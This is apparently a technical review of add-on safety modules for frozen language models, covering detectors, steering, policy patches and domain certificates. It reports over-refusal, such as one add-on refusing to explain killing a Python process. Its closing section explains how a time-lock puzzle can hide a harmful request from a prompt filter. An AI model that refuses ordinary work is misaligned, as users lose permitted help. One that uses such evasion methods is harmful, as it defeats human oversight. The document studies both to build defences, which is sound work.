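| Detector | Hate speech | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers | Errors in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, asked to judge | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
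| Separate model, 25 million weights | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Bottleneck layers beside the model | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Ladder side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate model, 7 billion weights | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

A linear probe detected harmful prompts as well as a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to detect them. The ladder network, a larger side network, helped mainly with detecting errors in summaries. On Mistral-7B, the probe scored 0.62 on that task and the ladder network scored 0.90. Even the ladder network added less than 1% to the arithmetic and about 5% to the running time.

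When asked directly, the model was barely better than chance at recognising harmful answers (first row), even though its hidden states contained enough information to do so. The probe was trained on labelled examples to extract that information.

HyperSafe suggests that an organisation might obtain such a detector without having any harmful prompts of its own. Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 18 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a side network that had learned from about 7,000 harmful prompts. They then used it to generate side networks for four versions it had not been trained on, and repeated this with two other groups of four. In all 12 cases, for both Llama and Qwen, the rate of harmful answers fell below 1% on three benchmarks. If the developer of the hospital's model supplied such a hypernetwork, the hospital would need only 50 typical medical prompts, although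 someone else would still have had to collect the labels used in training.

The comparison between HyperSafe and Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, is less convincing. The paper reports a "harmful rate" of 53.6% for Llama Guard on the BeaverTails benchmark. But the fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of those prompts with no filter, and adding a filter can't raise that figure. The 53.6% must be the share of prompts that Llama Guard let through, while HyperSafe's 0.1% counts harmful answers.

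### Changing the answer

A detector only decides when to intervene. For the reply itself, Krishna and colleagues trained another side network on pairs of better and worse answers, using Zephyr-7B because it had no explicit safety training. With $z_{\text{base}}$ for the frozen model's token scores and $z_{\text{side}}$ for the side network's, the combined system computes

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(\lambda z_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{side}}\big).$$

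At $\lambda = 1$ the user gets the original model. With one fixed $\lambda$ for all requests, the best setting cut the StrongREJECT score by 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score. The version in the table of five systems sets $\lambda$ to 1 for requests the detector classifies as safe and to 0 for the rest. It cut the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 98% of the MT-Bench score. Ordinary LoRA training on the same preference data was equally safe on StrongREJECT but kept only 90% of the MT-Bench score.

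Much of this improvement comes from deciding when to intervene. The side network wrote poorly without the base model's help, and its MT-Bench score dropped quickly as $\lambda$ fell. When the switch is on, the side network writes the whole reply to a harmful request. StrongREJECT gives low scores to useless replies as well as refusals, so some of the gain may come from bad writing. Krishna and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a stock refusal for every flagged prompt. In the comparison by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, a stock refusal prevented more harmful answers than steering did.

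Another version produces better text. It copies the last two blocks of the model and trains LoRA on the copies, leaving the originals unchanged. With the detector as a switch, this version kept the full MT-Bench score and reduced the StrongREJECT score to 0.11, but the copied blocks required 6% more arithmetic.

Policy patches can change a model's behaviour substantially with few trainable weights. A patch of fifty vectors of width 4,096 has about 200,000 weights, or 0.003% as many as Llama-2-7B. Arif and colleagues trained one such patch to stop the model from continuing provocative texts with toxic language. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 92.5% to 18.3%, while MMLU fell only from 45.7% to 45.1%. A LoRA adapter with 200 times as many weights, trained on the same data, reduced toxicity only slightly more. On Aya-23, a multilingual model, a patch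 almost eliminated toxic continuations, but MMLU fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

A patch trained on several tasks in sequence got worse at the first one. The team trained a patch for Llama-2 to reduce toxicity, after which 43% of prompts still produced toxic continuations. Further training to reduce gender bias raised the rate to 58%, even though half of the new training examples came from the toxicity task. After a third stage on refusing harmful requests, the rate was 85%. Averaging separately trained patches removed almost all of the protection. A hospital manual has many more than three rules, so an add-on trained on them one after another could have the same problem.

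### How much of the safety is extra refusing

The results in the table mean little without a test on harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The five studies differ a good deal in how well they test harmless requests.

Safe Transformer is the clearest example of an add-on that did well on its own test prompts but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Its classifier separated safe from unsafe held-out prompts almost perfectly. Feng and colleagues then tested the model on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. With the classifier setting the bit, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only about 32% of the safe ones, compared with 94.8% for the original model. For example, it refused to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task.

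The training data probably explain the difference. All the safe prompts came from one public collection and all the unsafe prompts from another, so a classifier can separate them by style and vocabulary without learning what makes a request harmful. Such a classifier would still score well on a held-out test drawn from the same collections.

HyperSafe has a similar weakness. Each side network was trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTails and safe prompts from the fine-tuned model's task, so it could do well by refusing anything that doesn't look like the task. Aliev and colleagues measured accuracy on those tasks, where this shortcut would not lower the score, and did not use a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. Even so, the Llama model lost 3.5 points on sorting news articles and 3.4 on general instructions. When they removed the loss term for extra safe prompts, average accuracy on four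 tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9%, while the harmful rate stayed near zero.

Arif and colleagues tested the patches that refuse harmful requests only on harmful prompts. For all three base models, the patched model and the safer model it imitates had the same perplexity to four decimal places, probably because both gave nearly identical refusals every time. The results don't show whether the patches always refuse, though they may well answer ordinary questions normally. A plain instruction to generate safe responses had already reduced attack success for Llama-3-8B from 68% to 28%.

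Sharma and colleagues measured how often each model refused harmful and safe prompts, and found that Sysformer's effects differed between models. Llama-2 with its standard system prompt refused 70% of the safe prompts in JailbreakBench. Sysformer reduced this to 7%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 90%. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised refusals of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% and of safe prompts from 3% to 20%. Llama-3.1-8B had the best outcome, refusing 97% of harmful prompts and only 3% of safe ones.

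These percentages come from 30 harmful and 30 safe test prompts, so a single prompt moves a rate by 3.3 points. Sharma and colleagues say that Sysformer matches or beats LoRA on the gap between refusal rates for harmful and safe prompts. That is mostly true on JailbreakBench, where Sysformer beat LoRA for four of the five models. On the larger StrongREJECT set, it won once, tied once and lost three times. Sysformer also gave no extra protection against jailbreaks until the team added examples of them to the training data.

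### What the labels contribute

Small modules can make a frozen model refuse more harmful requests, and Sysformer shows that they can sometimes reduce unnecessary refusals as well. The hospital's 32 bottleneck modules would have about 80 times as many weights as a policy patch, so they are unlikely to fail for lack of weights. It is doubtful, however, whether training them on medical text and a manual would teach them anything about refusing.

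Arif and colleagues trained their toxicity patches in two stages. The patch first learned to predict a safer model's answers, and then learned from pairs of answers which one to prefer. After the first stage, the patched model wrote fluently but was almost as toxic as before, and it ranked the safer answer higher only about half the time. Both measures improved in the second stage. Learning to predict text was therefore not enough to make the model much less toxic, even when the text came from a model chosen for its safety, and the hospital's textbooks would give a weaker signal than that text did.

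Krishna and colleagues trained their improved side network by next-token prediction on web text and general instructions before the preference stage. A StrongREJECT score between the two stages would have shown how this unlabelled training alone affects safety, but they report scores only after the preference stage.

Labels don't guarantee an improvement either. Paramkusham took adapters trained on medical, legal and financial questions and continued training them on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, the same dataset Krishna and colleagues used. Attack success hardly changed in the two models that already refused. He trained for one pass at a low learning rate, while Krishna and colleagues trained for ten passes on a model that had not learned to refuse, so the results are compatible. They suggest that labelled data helps most when it trains a behaviour the model lacks.

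### The missing comparison

To test whether unlabelled text can have the same effect, researchers would have to train one architecture several times, changing only the text. They could use the hospital's design, which places a bottleneck module after each block of a frozen 8-billion-parameter chat model. Every version would have the same starting values and train for the same number of tokens and steps.

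| Version | Training text | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Text sampled from the general web | Against the original model: the effect of training the modules at all |
| Domain | Medical corpus | Against random text: the effect of the medical content |
| Domain and policy | Medical corpus, partly replaced by text about the hospital's rules | Against domain text: the effect of the rules |
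| Labelled | Medical corpus, partly replaced by harmful and harmless prompts with suitable replies | Against both unlabelled medical versions: what labels add |

Without the version trained on random text, which is easy to overlook, researchers could mistake a general effect of training for a benefit of medical text. As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on 9,000 helpful answers with no refusal examples added. Average attack success fell from 24.1% to 16.6%, and compliance with safe XSTest prompts fell from 94.8% to 84.8%. Seth and colleagues found that harmless training weakened refusals, so training without refusal examples can either strengthen or weaken them.

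Existing work covers only parts of the table. Arazzi and colleagues compared domain-only adapters with safety-trained ones, but on models that had never learned to refuse. Paramkusham trained adapters on models that already refuse, but used question-answer pairs rather than raw text.

Each version would need three measurements:

- **Harm.** The test set should report medical requests such as the prescription question separately from off-domain ones such as the fake-receipts request. It should also include jailbreaks. If the original model already refuses 97% of plain requests, those requests leave almost no room for improvement.
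- **Unnecessary refusal.** Harmless requests that sound dangerous are the most useful here. For the hospital, one might be "How do pharmacists verify an oxycodone prescription?"
- **In-domain accuracy.** Medical exam questions are a start, but judges should also compare full answers to questions like the metformin one.

In Paramkusham's experiments, the adapters' loss on held-out domain questions hardly differed between random seeds, but attack success varied much more. The researchers should therefore repeat every run with several seeds. They also must not use harmful prompts to choose settings for the unlabelled versions.

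The test sets also need to be large. Suppose attack success rises from 10% to 13.3%, about the average increase that Paramkusham found. With 30 prompts, that would be one more successful attack. To detect the increase with 80% probability, a study would need roughly 1,500 prompts per version if it treated each version's results as an independent sample. It would need fewer if it gave every version the same prompts and compared the answers prompt by prompt.

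Preference training requires a moderate amount of compute. Krishna and colleagues report that each run takes 15 to 25 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, four versions with three seeds each would take between one and two weeks.

The results would support the proposal if the domain-and-policy version achieved much of the labelled version's reduction in harm without refusing more harmless requests. If it refused harmful and harmless requests alike more often, the hospital could get the same effect from a stricter system prompt. If medical text did no better than random web text, the case for the method would have to rest on its parts other than the domain corpus.

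## What can be proved about a model with add-ons

A proof can cover every prompt, while even a large test covers only the prompts somebody thought to try. However, a proof often establishes much less than safety. The strongest guarantee for an add-on applies to the model after engineers remove the add-on.

### Getting the original model back

Detaching the modules restores the original model exactly, because every frozen block then receives the same input as before. If the add-on causes problems, the hospital can return to a model it has already tested.

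To restore the original model exactly, the software must turn the add-ons off and discard any key-value cache that it computed with them on. If engineers merged a LoRA update into the stored weights, subtracting it can leave small rounding errors, so they should keep an untouched copy. Anyone can confirm that the copy is unchanged by checking its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file.

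The guarantee covers the running system only for inputs that open no gate. For all other inputs, engineers need a limit on what the modules do.

### Limiting what each module can do

The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function $c$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if, for all hidden states $u$ and $v$,

$$\|c(u) - c(v)\| \le K\,\|u - v\|.$$

A function has a Lipschitz constant of $K$ if its outputs are never more than $K$ times as far apart as its inputs. When functions follow one another, their constants multiply. A matrix's constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives about 1.13 for GELU, a smoother alternative. With ReLU, engineers can therefore hold a bottleneck module's correction to $K = 0.05$ by rescaling its matrices after each training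 step so that the largest singular value is at most 1 for $W_{\text{down}}$ and 0.05 for $W_{\text{up}}$.

The module adds this correction to its input, so $f(h) = h + c(h)$. The triangle inequality then gives a limit in each direction, as *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) shows:

$$(1-K)\,\|u-v\| \;\le\; \|f(u)-f(v)\| \;\le\; (1+K)\,\|u-v\|.$$

With $K = 0.05$, one module can change the distance between two states by at most 5%. Over 32 modules in a row, the distance is multiplied by a factor between $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$ and $1.05^{32} \approx 4.8$.

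This calculation ignores the frozen blocks, which sit between the modules and can change distances far more than the modules do. For the whole model, it proves only that adding the modules multiplies any upper limit on how much the frozen blocks stretch distances by at most 4.8. There is no matching lower limit, because a frozen block may merge two different states.

Each bottleneck module moves a state by at most 5% of the state's length. The module has no fixed term and uses ReLU, so its correction to a zero vector is zero, and setting $v = 0$ in the definition of the Lipschitz constant gives $\|c(h)\| \le 0.05\,\|h\|$. A small Lipschitz constant alone wouldn't guarantee a small correction, because a module that adds the same long vector to every state has a constant of zero.

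Even this does not protect refusals. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the model refuses when its state is above 2. One module can lower a state of 3 to no less than 2.85, so the model still refuses. After 32 modules in a row, the state could be as low as 0.58, and the model would no longer refuse.

### Why a small change cannot bring a distant state in

The lower limit also restricts what the map can achieve. Suppose the modules leave every medical state $m$ exactly where it is, as the hospital would like for the metformin question. Then for a tax state $t$,

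$$\|f(t) - m\| = \|f(t) - f(m)\| \ge 0.95\,\|t - m\|.$$

Each module can therefore remove at most 5% of the distance to the nearest medical state. If medical states lie between −2 and 2, a tax state at 10 starts 8 units outside that range. After 32 modules, it is still at least 1.55 units outside.

A looser limit allows a stronger pull. To bring that state within 0.1 of the domain, the modules would need a $K$ of about 0.13, which would raise the limit on stretching from 4.8 to about 50. The hospital has to choose between a map that provably changes little and one that could do what the proposal requires.

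Modules with $K$ below 1 are also reversible. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) sets out how to recover the input $x$ from the output $y$, by starting with a guess and repeating

$$x_{k+1} = y - c(x_k).$$

With $K = 0.05$, each round reduces the error at least twentyfold. Such a module never merges two different states, so it preserves whatever information the model needs for a refusal, although the frozen blocks may no longer use it correctly. For the same reason, the module can't completely erase the information that a question is about tax.

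### BlockCert and the missing constants

To find out what small changes do to the final output, one has to include the frozen blocks. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves a formula for this. Let $L_i$ be the Lipschitz constant of block $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ the largest difference between the outputs of that block and its replacement for the same input. A difference $e$ that enters a block grows to at most $L_i e$, and the replacement adds at most $\varepsilon_i$. Repeating this step through all $n$ blocks gives

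$$\|\hat F(x) - F(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j,$$

where $F$ is the original model and $\hat F$ the changed one. Andric wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The formula applies to an add-on because a block followed by its module counts as a replacement block. If engineers cap the length of every correction at 0.1, each $\varepsilon_i$ is at most 0.1 for every input. With 32 blocks whose constants are all 1, the final hidden state changes by at most 3.2. If the constants are all 1.5, the limit is about 86,000.

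BlockCert assumes these constants, and nobody has useful ones for ordinary language models. Standard attention has no finite constant over all inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan explain that its bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. Andric estimated constants between 160,000 and 600,000 for five of the 22 blocks in TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. Part of that calculation holds only within a small region of hidden states. If every block had the lowest of these values, a change in the first block could grow by a factor of $10^{109}$ by the end of the model.

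Andric observed far smaller changes. He scaled the output of one feed-forward part in TinyLlama to about a third of its original size. The largest change grew roughly tenfold, from 4.26 at that block to 42.23 at the end of the model six blocks later. By a keyword count, the edited model refused three of 12 harmful prompts, up from none, and still answered the harmless ones.

BlockCert's certificates for real models record the largest error on a fixed set of prompts (ten in the harder TinyLlama test), so they don't establish the values of $\varepsilon_i$ for all inputs either. They include hashes of the files so that others can repeat the measurement. Andric made each replacement block by copying the original weights into different software, so the errors were purely numerical. The certificates are good evidence that the copies are faithful, but they don't cover a trained module that is meant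 to change hidden states.

One could instead build a base model whose blocks have small Lipschitz constants. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) tried this with a 145-million-parameter model. A version with a proved constant below 10 predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, the proved bound had to rise to $10^{264}$. This approach also requires training a new model, which the add-on is meant to avoid.

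### Steering towards a learned safe region

A limit on the size of a change treats all directions alike. In *Barrier Steering* (2026), Tran, Verma and colleagues instead try to guarantee that hidden states move towards a region associated with safe answers, using a method called BarrierSteer.

The team first needs questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They run these through the frozen model and save the hidden state after block 20 for each token of the answer. Every token gets the label of the whole answer, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe answer count as unsafe. Small networks called barriers then learn functions $b_k(h)$. A safe state should make all of them zero or positive, and an unsafe state should make at least one negative. A smooth formula combines them:

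$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}.$$

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so $B(h)$ never exceeds the smallest $b_k(h)$. Therefore, if $B(h) \ge 0$, the state satisfies every barrier.

While the model writes, the method treats the change from the previous token's state to the current one, $v = h_t - h_{t-1}$, as a movement. It replaces $v$ with the nearest movement $u$ that satisfies

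$$\nabla B(h_t)\cdot u + \alpha B(h_t) \ge 0,$$

and the state becomes $h_{t-1} + u$. The solution has a closed form. If $v$ already meets the condition, nothing changes. Otherwise the method adds just enough of the gradient $\nabla B$ to meet it.

Suppose again that states have one coordinate, but that states up to 2 are safe, so $B(h) = 2 - h$, and let $\alpha = 0.01$. If the state moves from 1 to 3, the method cancels the move and puts the state at 0.99. If it moves from 4 to 3, the method leaves it at 3, still outside the safe region, because it is already moving towards that region. The condition guarantees this progress, but the progress can be slow. With this $\alpha$, a violation only has to halve in about 69 tokens.

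The table shows how four models behaved before and after steering with $\alpha = 0.01$. The training data also used the nine known attacks, but with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model, and the team used it only for testing.

| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
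|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

These are strong results against known attacks, with a modest increase in unnecessary refusals. However, the Qwen model's arithmetic accuracy almost halved. It stayed at 13.0% even when the steering strength was cut to a tenth, and several rival steering methods caused a similar drop, so the cause may lie in the test set-up. Stronger steering gave more protection but damaged the model. At $\alpha = 1$, the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time on Qwen, but the model refused 77% of the harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

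Barriers can also be combined. Tran, Verma and colleagues trained 14 separately, one for each category of risk. Without steering, Qwen gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. With a single barrier the rate averaged 4.7%, and with all 14 it was 0.9%. A hospital with labelled examples could train one barrier for each rule in its manual.

BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee on text, for two reasons. Its theorem is about the learned region, which may not match what people mean by safe. The theorem is also about hidden states, and a state inside the region can still lead to a harmful sentence. It also assumes that the difference between two tokens' states describes the model's behaviour well over a single step. These conditions matter in practice, since the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma. Because all of BarrierSteer's training depends on safety labels,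 its results are not evidence that a map trained on medical text alone would work.

### A limit on each forbidden answer

A guarantee about text has to examine the text. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this with an algorithm called VALID. It needs a general model $L$, which writes the answers, and a guide model $G$, a small language model trained only on text from the domain. Given a prompt $x$, the system works as follows:

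1. $L$ proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens.
2. The system accepts $y$ if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where $k$ is a fixed allowance in bits per token.
3. If it rejects $y$, it asks for another proposal, up to $T$ in all. After $T$ rejections it returns "Abstained".

Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the user receives $y$. Write $r$ for the probability that the system rejects a proposal to this prompt, and let $a$ be 1 if it accepts $y$ and 0 if it does not. The system reaches round $t$ only after $t-1$ rejections, so

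$$M(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{\,t-1}\, L(y \mid x)\, a.$$

If $a = 0$, the user never receives $y$. If $a = 1$, the acceptance rule means that $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. Since $r^{\,t-1}$ is at most 1, each of the $T$ terms is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, and therefore

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y).$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

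How useful the bound is depends on how surprising the guide finds the answer. A guide that spends $b$ bits per token gives an answer of $N$ tokens a probability of $2^{-bN}$. For $N = 50$, $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, the results are:

| Bits per token | $G(y)$ | Upper bound on $M(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2^{-400}$ | $2^{-300}$ |
| 3 | $2^{-150}$ | $2^{-50}$ |
| 1.5 | $2^{-75}$ | $2^{25}$ |

The last bound is useless, because no probability exceeds 1. With one proposal, the bound is below 1 only if the answer's negative log-probability under the guide averages more than $k$ bits per token. A medical guide would probably assign low probabilities to the tokens of an answer to the fake-receipts request. It might assign high ones to the tokens of an answer to the prescription question, since that answer is medical text.

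A jailbreak that makes an answer more likely under $L$ also widens the gap between $L$ and the guide, which makes the system more likely to reject the answer. Suppose a prompt makes $L$ write a particular 50-token tax answer half the time, and the guide's log loss on that answer is 8 bits per token. The guide's total loss is 400 bits and $L$'s is 1, so the gap is 399 bits. The allowance is 100 bits, so the system rejects the answer. The same rule also causes mistaken refusals. If a good medical answer has a log loss of 1 bit per token under $L$ and 4 under the guide, the gap of 3 bits per token exceeds the allowance of 2.

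### One string at a time

The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately, so it does not limit the total probability of receiving some forbidden answer. For example, with 64 possible choices at each of 50 positions, there are $2^{300}$ different answers, and if each has a limit of $2^{-300}$, the limits add up to 1.

Adding the bounds for all forbidden answers of $N$ tokens gives a total bound of $2^{kN}\,T\,G(\mathcal{F})$, where $G(\mathcal{F})$ is the probability that the guide writes one of them. In the example, the total bound is useful only if $G(\mathcal{F})$ is below $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, and no feasible amount of sampling could confirm that. Emde and colleagues regard the sum as intractable because the forbidden set is too large to list and too hard to define. Their domain certificate instead takes the largest bound over all forbidden answers, and in practice they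 calculate it on a finite test set.

This makes the certificate easy to misread. For example, the team proposes a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from the forbidden test set per year. That limit is low enough if the set contains a single answer, but with 1,000 answers, each at the limit, the certificate would allow about 315 forbidden answers a year.

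In the medical experiment, $L$ was Llama-3-8B. The guide was a 184-million-parameter network that the team trained from scratch, first on about 200,000 medical questions and answers and then on $L$'s own answers. General-knowledge answers from SQuAD served as forbidden text. With a certificate of $10^{-5}$, the system wrongly rejected 15% of the legitimate answers. When it wrongly rejected 10%, the bound was below $10^{-10}$ for at least 95% of the forbidden answers.

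The guide needs no safety labels, so VALID comes closer to fitting the hospital's situation than BarrierSteer does. But the guide judges the answer without seeing the question, and Emde and colleagues say VALID probably can't align a model, only "shush" it.

### PRISM's stronger guides

A guide model trained from scratch learns little beyond what is in its training text. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B instead. Without further training, a pretrained model would assign tax advice as high a probability as medical advice, so the paper's method, PRISM, trains it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects, labelled by subject rather than by harm.

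The team compared four training objectives. The simplest, gradient ascent, raises the probability of medical answers and lowers that of the others:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{medical}}\big[\log G(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\big[\log G(y)\big].$$

Two others, DPO and a related method, NPO, do something similar but discourage large changes from the guide's starting point. The fourth method turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score.

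The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. An answer counts only if it is correct and the certified system accepts it.

| Guide | No certificate | Limit of $10^{-5}$ | Limit of $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang, Qian and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
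| PRISM, NPO | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM, DPO | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM, classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The first two rows use the same kind of guide, and the second team used the first team's published version. The difference between the two rows is probably due to their test sets of forbidden answers. A domain certificate depends on the worst answer in the set, and Zhang, Qian and colleagues drew their answers from more varied sources, including real conversations with chatbots. A certificate therefore means little without the list of answers it was tested on.

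The classifier's near-perfect result probably overstates its accuracy. The benchmark uses reference answers from the dataset, and in a separate test the classifier wrongly rejected only 0.1% of such answers. It wrongly rejected 8.6% of the medical answers when Llama-3-8B wrote them, as the model would in use.

The classifier also recognised false medical explanations better than the other guides, with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the published VALID guide. But a language model had written the false explanations, and much of the off-domain training text was machine-written too, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the style of machine-written text.

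### Whether the classifier keeps the proof

The PRISM paper gives no separate proof for a classifier's score, which is not a probability of producing a text. The argument for a single string still holds if the same positive score $S(y)$ replaces $G(y)$ in both the acceptance rule and the bound, because no step of the derivation requires the guide's values to add up to 1. An accepted answer then satisfies $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} S(y)$.

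However, a filter that blocks every answer on a fixed list has a perfect certificate for that list, because the probability of receiving a listed answer is zero whatever the prompt. A confident classifier behaves almost like such a filter, which would explain why its accuracy is the same at both limits in the table. The certificate then shows only that the classifier rejects the test answers, not how many other forbidden answers it would mistake for medicine.

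The values of a real probability model add up to 1, so at most $2^{300}$ texts can have a probability of $2^{-300}$ or more. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $2^{850}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, so nearly all of them must have a probability below $2^{-300}$. A classifier's scores don't have to add up to 1, so any number of these texts can get a high score.

### Any generator gets the same certificate

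VALID's bound contains the guide model, the allowance and the number of attempts, but not the model that writes the answers. The derivation uses only one fact about that model, which is that it proposes $y$ with the probability $L(y \mid x)$ that appears in the acceptance rule. If $A$ is the same model with an add-on, replacing $L$ with $A$ throughout gives

$$M_A(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y).$$

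The limit is the same for the original model and for one that somebody has trained to cause harm. For example, a model might always write the same forbidden answer of 50 tokens, which gives that answer a probability of 1. If the answer takes 8 bits per token under the guide, the gap is 400 bits, which exceeds the allowance of 100, so the user always gets "Abstained".

The certificate therefore comes from the guide model and the acceptance rule, not the add-on. An add-on can affect how often good answers pass, for example by bringing their wording closer to text the guide rates as typical. It can also help bad answers pass. If the map turns the tax question into a fluent reply about medical equipment, a medical guide will probably rate that reply as typical.

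Engineers who add modules to a certified system could also invalidate the proof by accident. Suppose the model with its add-on writes a forbidden answer half the time, but the software still calculates $L(y \mid x)$ with the modules off and gets $2^{-350}$. If $G(y) = 2^{-400}$, the gap appears to be 50 bits, and the system accepts the answer. Users receive it half the time, despite a supposed limit of $2^{-300}$. Changing the sampling temperature without adjusting the calculation can cause the same error.

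### Guarantees that depend on the add-on

Other methods examine the model that is actually running, so their results can show whether an add-on helped. Those results are not guaranteed to hold for every prompt.

*BEAVER* (2025) takes one prompt and a rule that a program can check, and calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that the model's answer obeys the rule. It adds up the probabilities of possible answers as it checks them. If answers with a total probability of 0.90 obey the rule, 0.04 break it and 0.06 remain unchecked, the true probability is between 0.90 and 0.96. The hospital could compare the limits when the modules are on and when they are off, one question at a time.

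Rules such as "do not help anyone obtain controlled drugs" are harder to check, and harmful answers from a well-trained model may be too rare to find by sampling. If 1,000 sampled answers to a prompt are all harmless, a standard 99% confidence interval for the probability of harm runs from zero to about 0.5%. Lowering the upper end to one in a million would take over five million samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead raises the lower end, by guiding the model towards harmful answers while keeping the lower bound valid. This can prove that a prompt is dangerous even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful answers.

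A statistical certificate can cover many prompts at once. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a random sample of prompts and answers to bound, at a chosen confidence level, the average error of a safety judge, a model that checks another model's answers. The sample may include attacks, but the model's weights, decoding method, system prompt and mix of prompts must stay the same after certification. Attaching an add-on changes the model that writes the answers, so the hospital would have to collect a new sample then and each time it retrained the modules.

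## How the protection fails

An assistant that passes all its tests can still fail later, because attackers write new prompts and engineers change the models. For some models, there is a proof that no fast filter can catch every harmful prompt.

### Models that no fast filter can guard

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers an untrusted language model behind a filter that screens its prompts. Engineers can try prompts on the model and read its answers while training the filter, but the finished filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights. The filter must run much faster than the model, since an operator who could afford a stronger filter could spend the money on a trustworthy model instead. It must also accept ordinary prompts. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), if the model takes $t$ steps, the filter can take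 only $t^\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the filter for a model that takes a trillion steps can take only a million.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request with a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its author can do quickly and everyone else only slowly. The version Ball and colleagues use starts from a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping the remainder after division by $n$:

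$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq.$$

Only the author knows the large primes $p$ and $q$. Cryptographers believe that nobody else can skip any of the squarings or do them in parallel. The author can compute $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ and then $r^e \bmod n$, which gives the same result.

If $n = 5 \times 11 = 55$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The author instead computes $2^{10} \bmod 40 = 24$ and then $2^{24} \bmod 55 = 16$. This saves no work when $t$ is only 10. But if $t$ is a billion and $n$ has 2,048 binary digits, the author needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion.

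Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like the random digits that a text generator needs to choose its words. The attacker's generator uses the encrypted request in place of those digits, so the prompt it writes looks like any other. A specially built model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

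Three further results allow the filter more time but require other conditions.

| What the filter checks | Time allowed | What the model does | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model's | Solves hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | Publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching private key | Public-key encryption exists |
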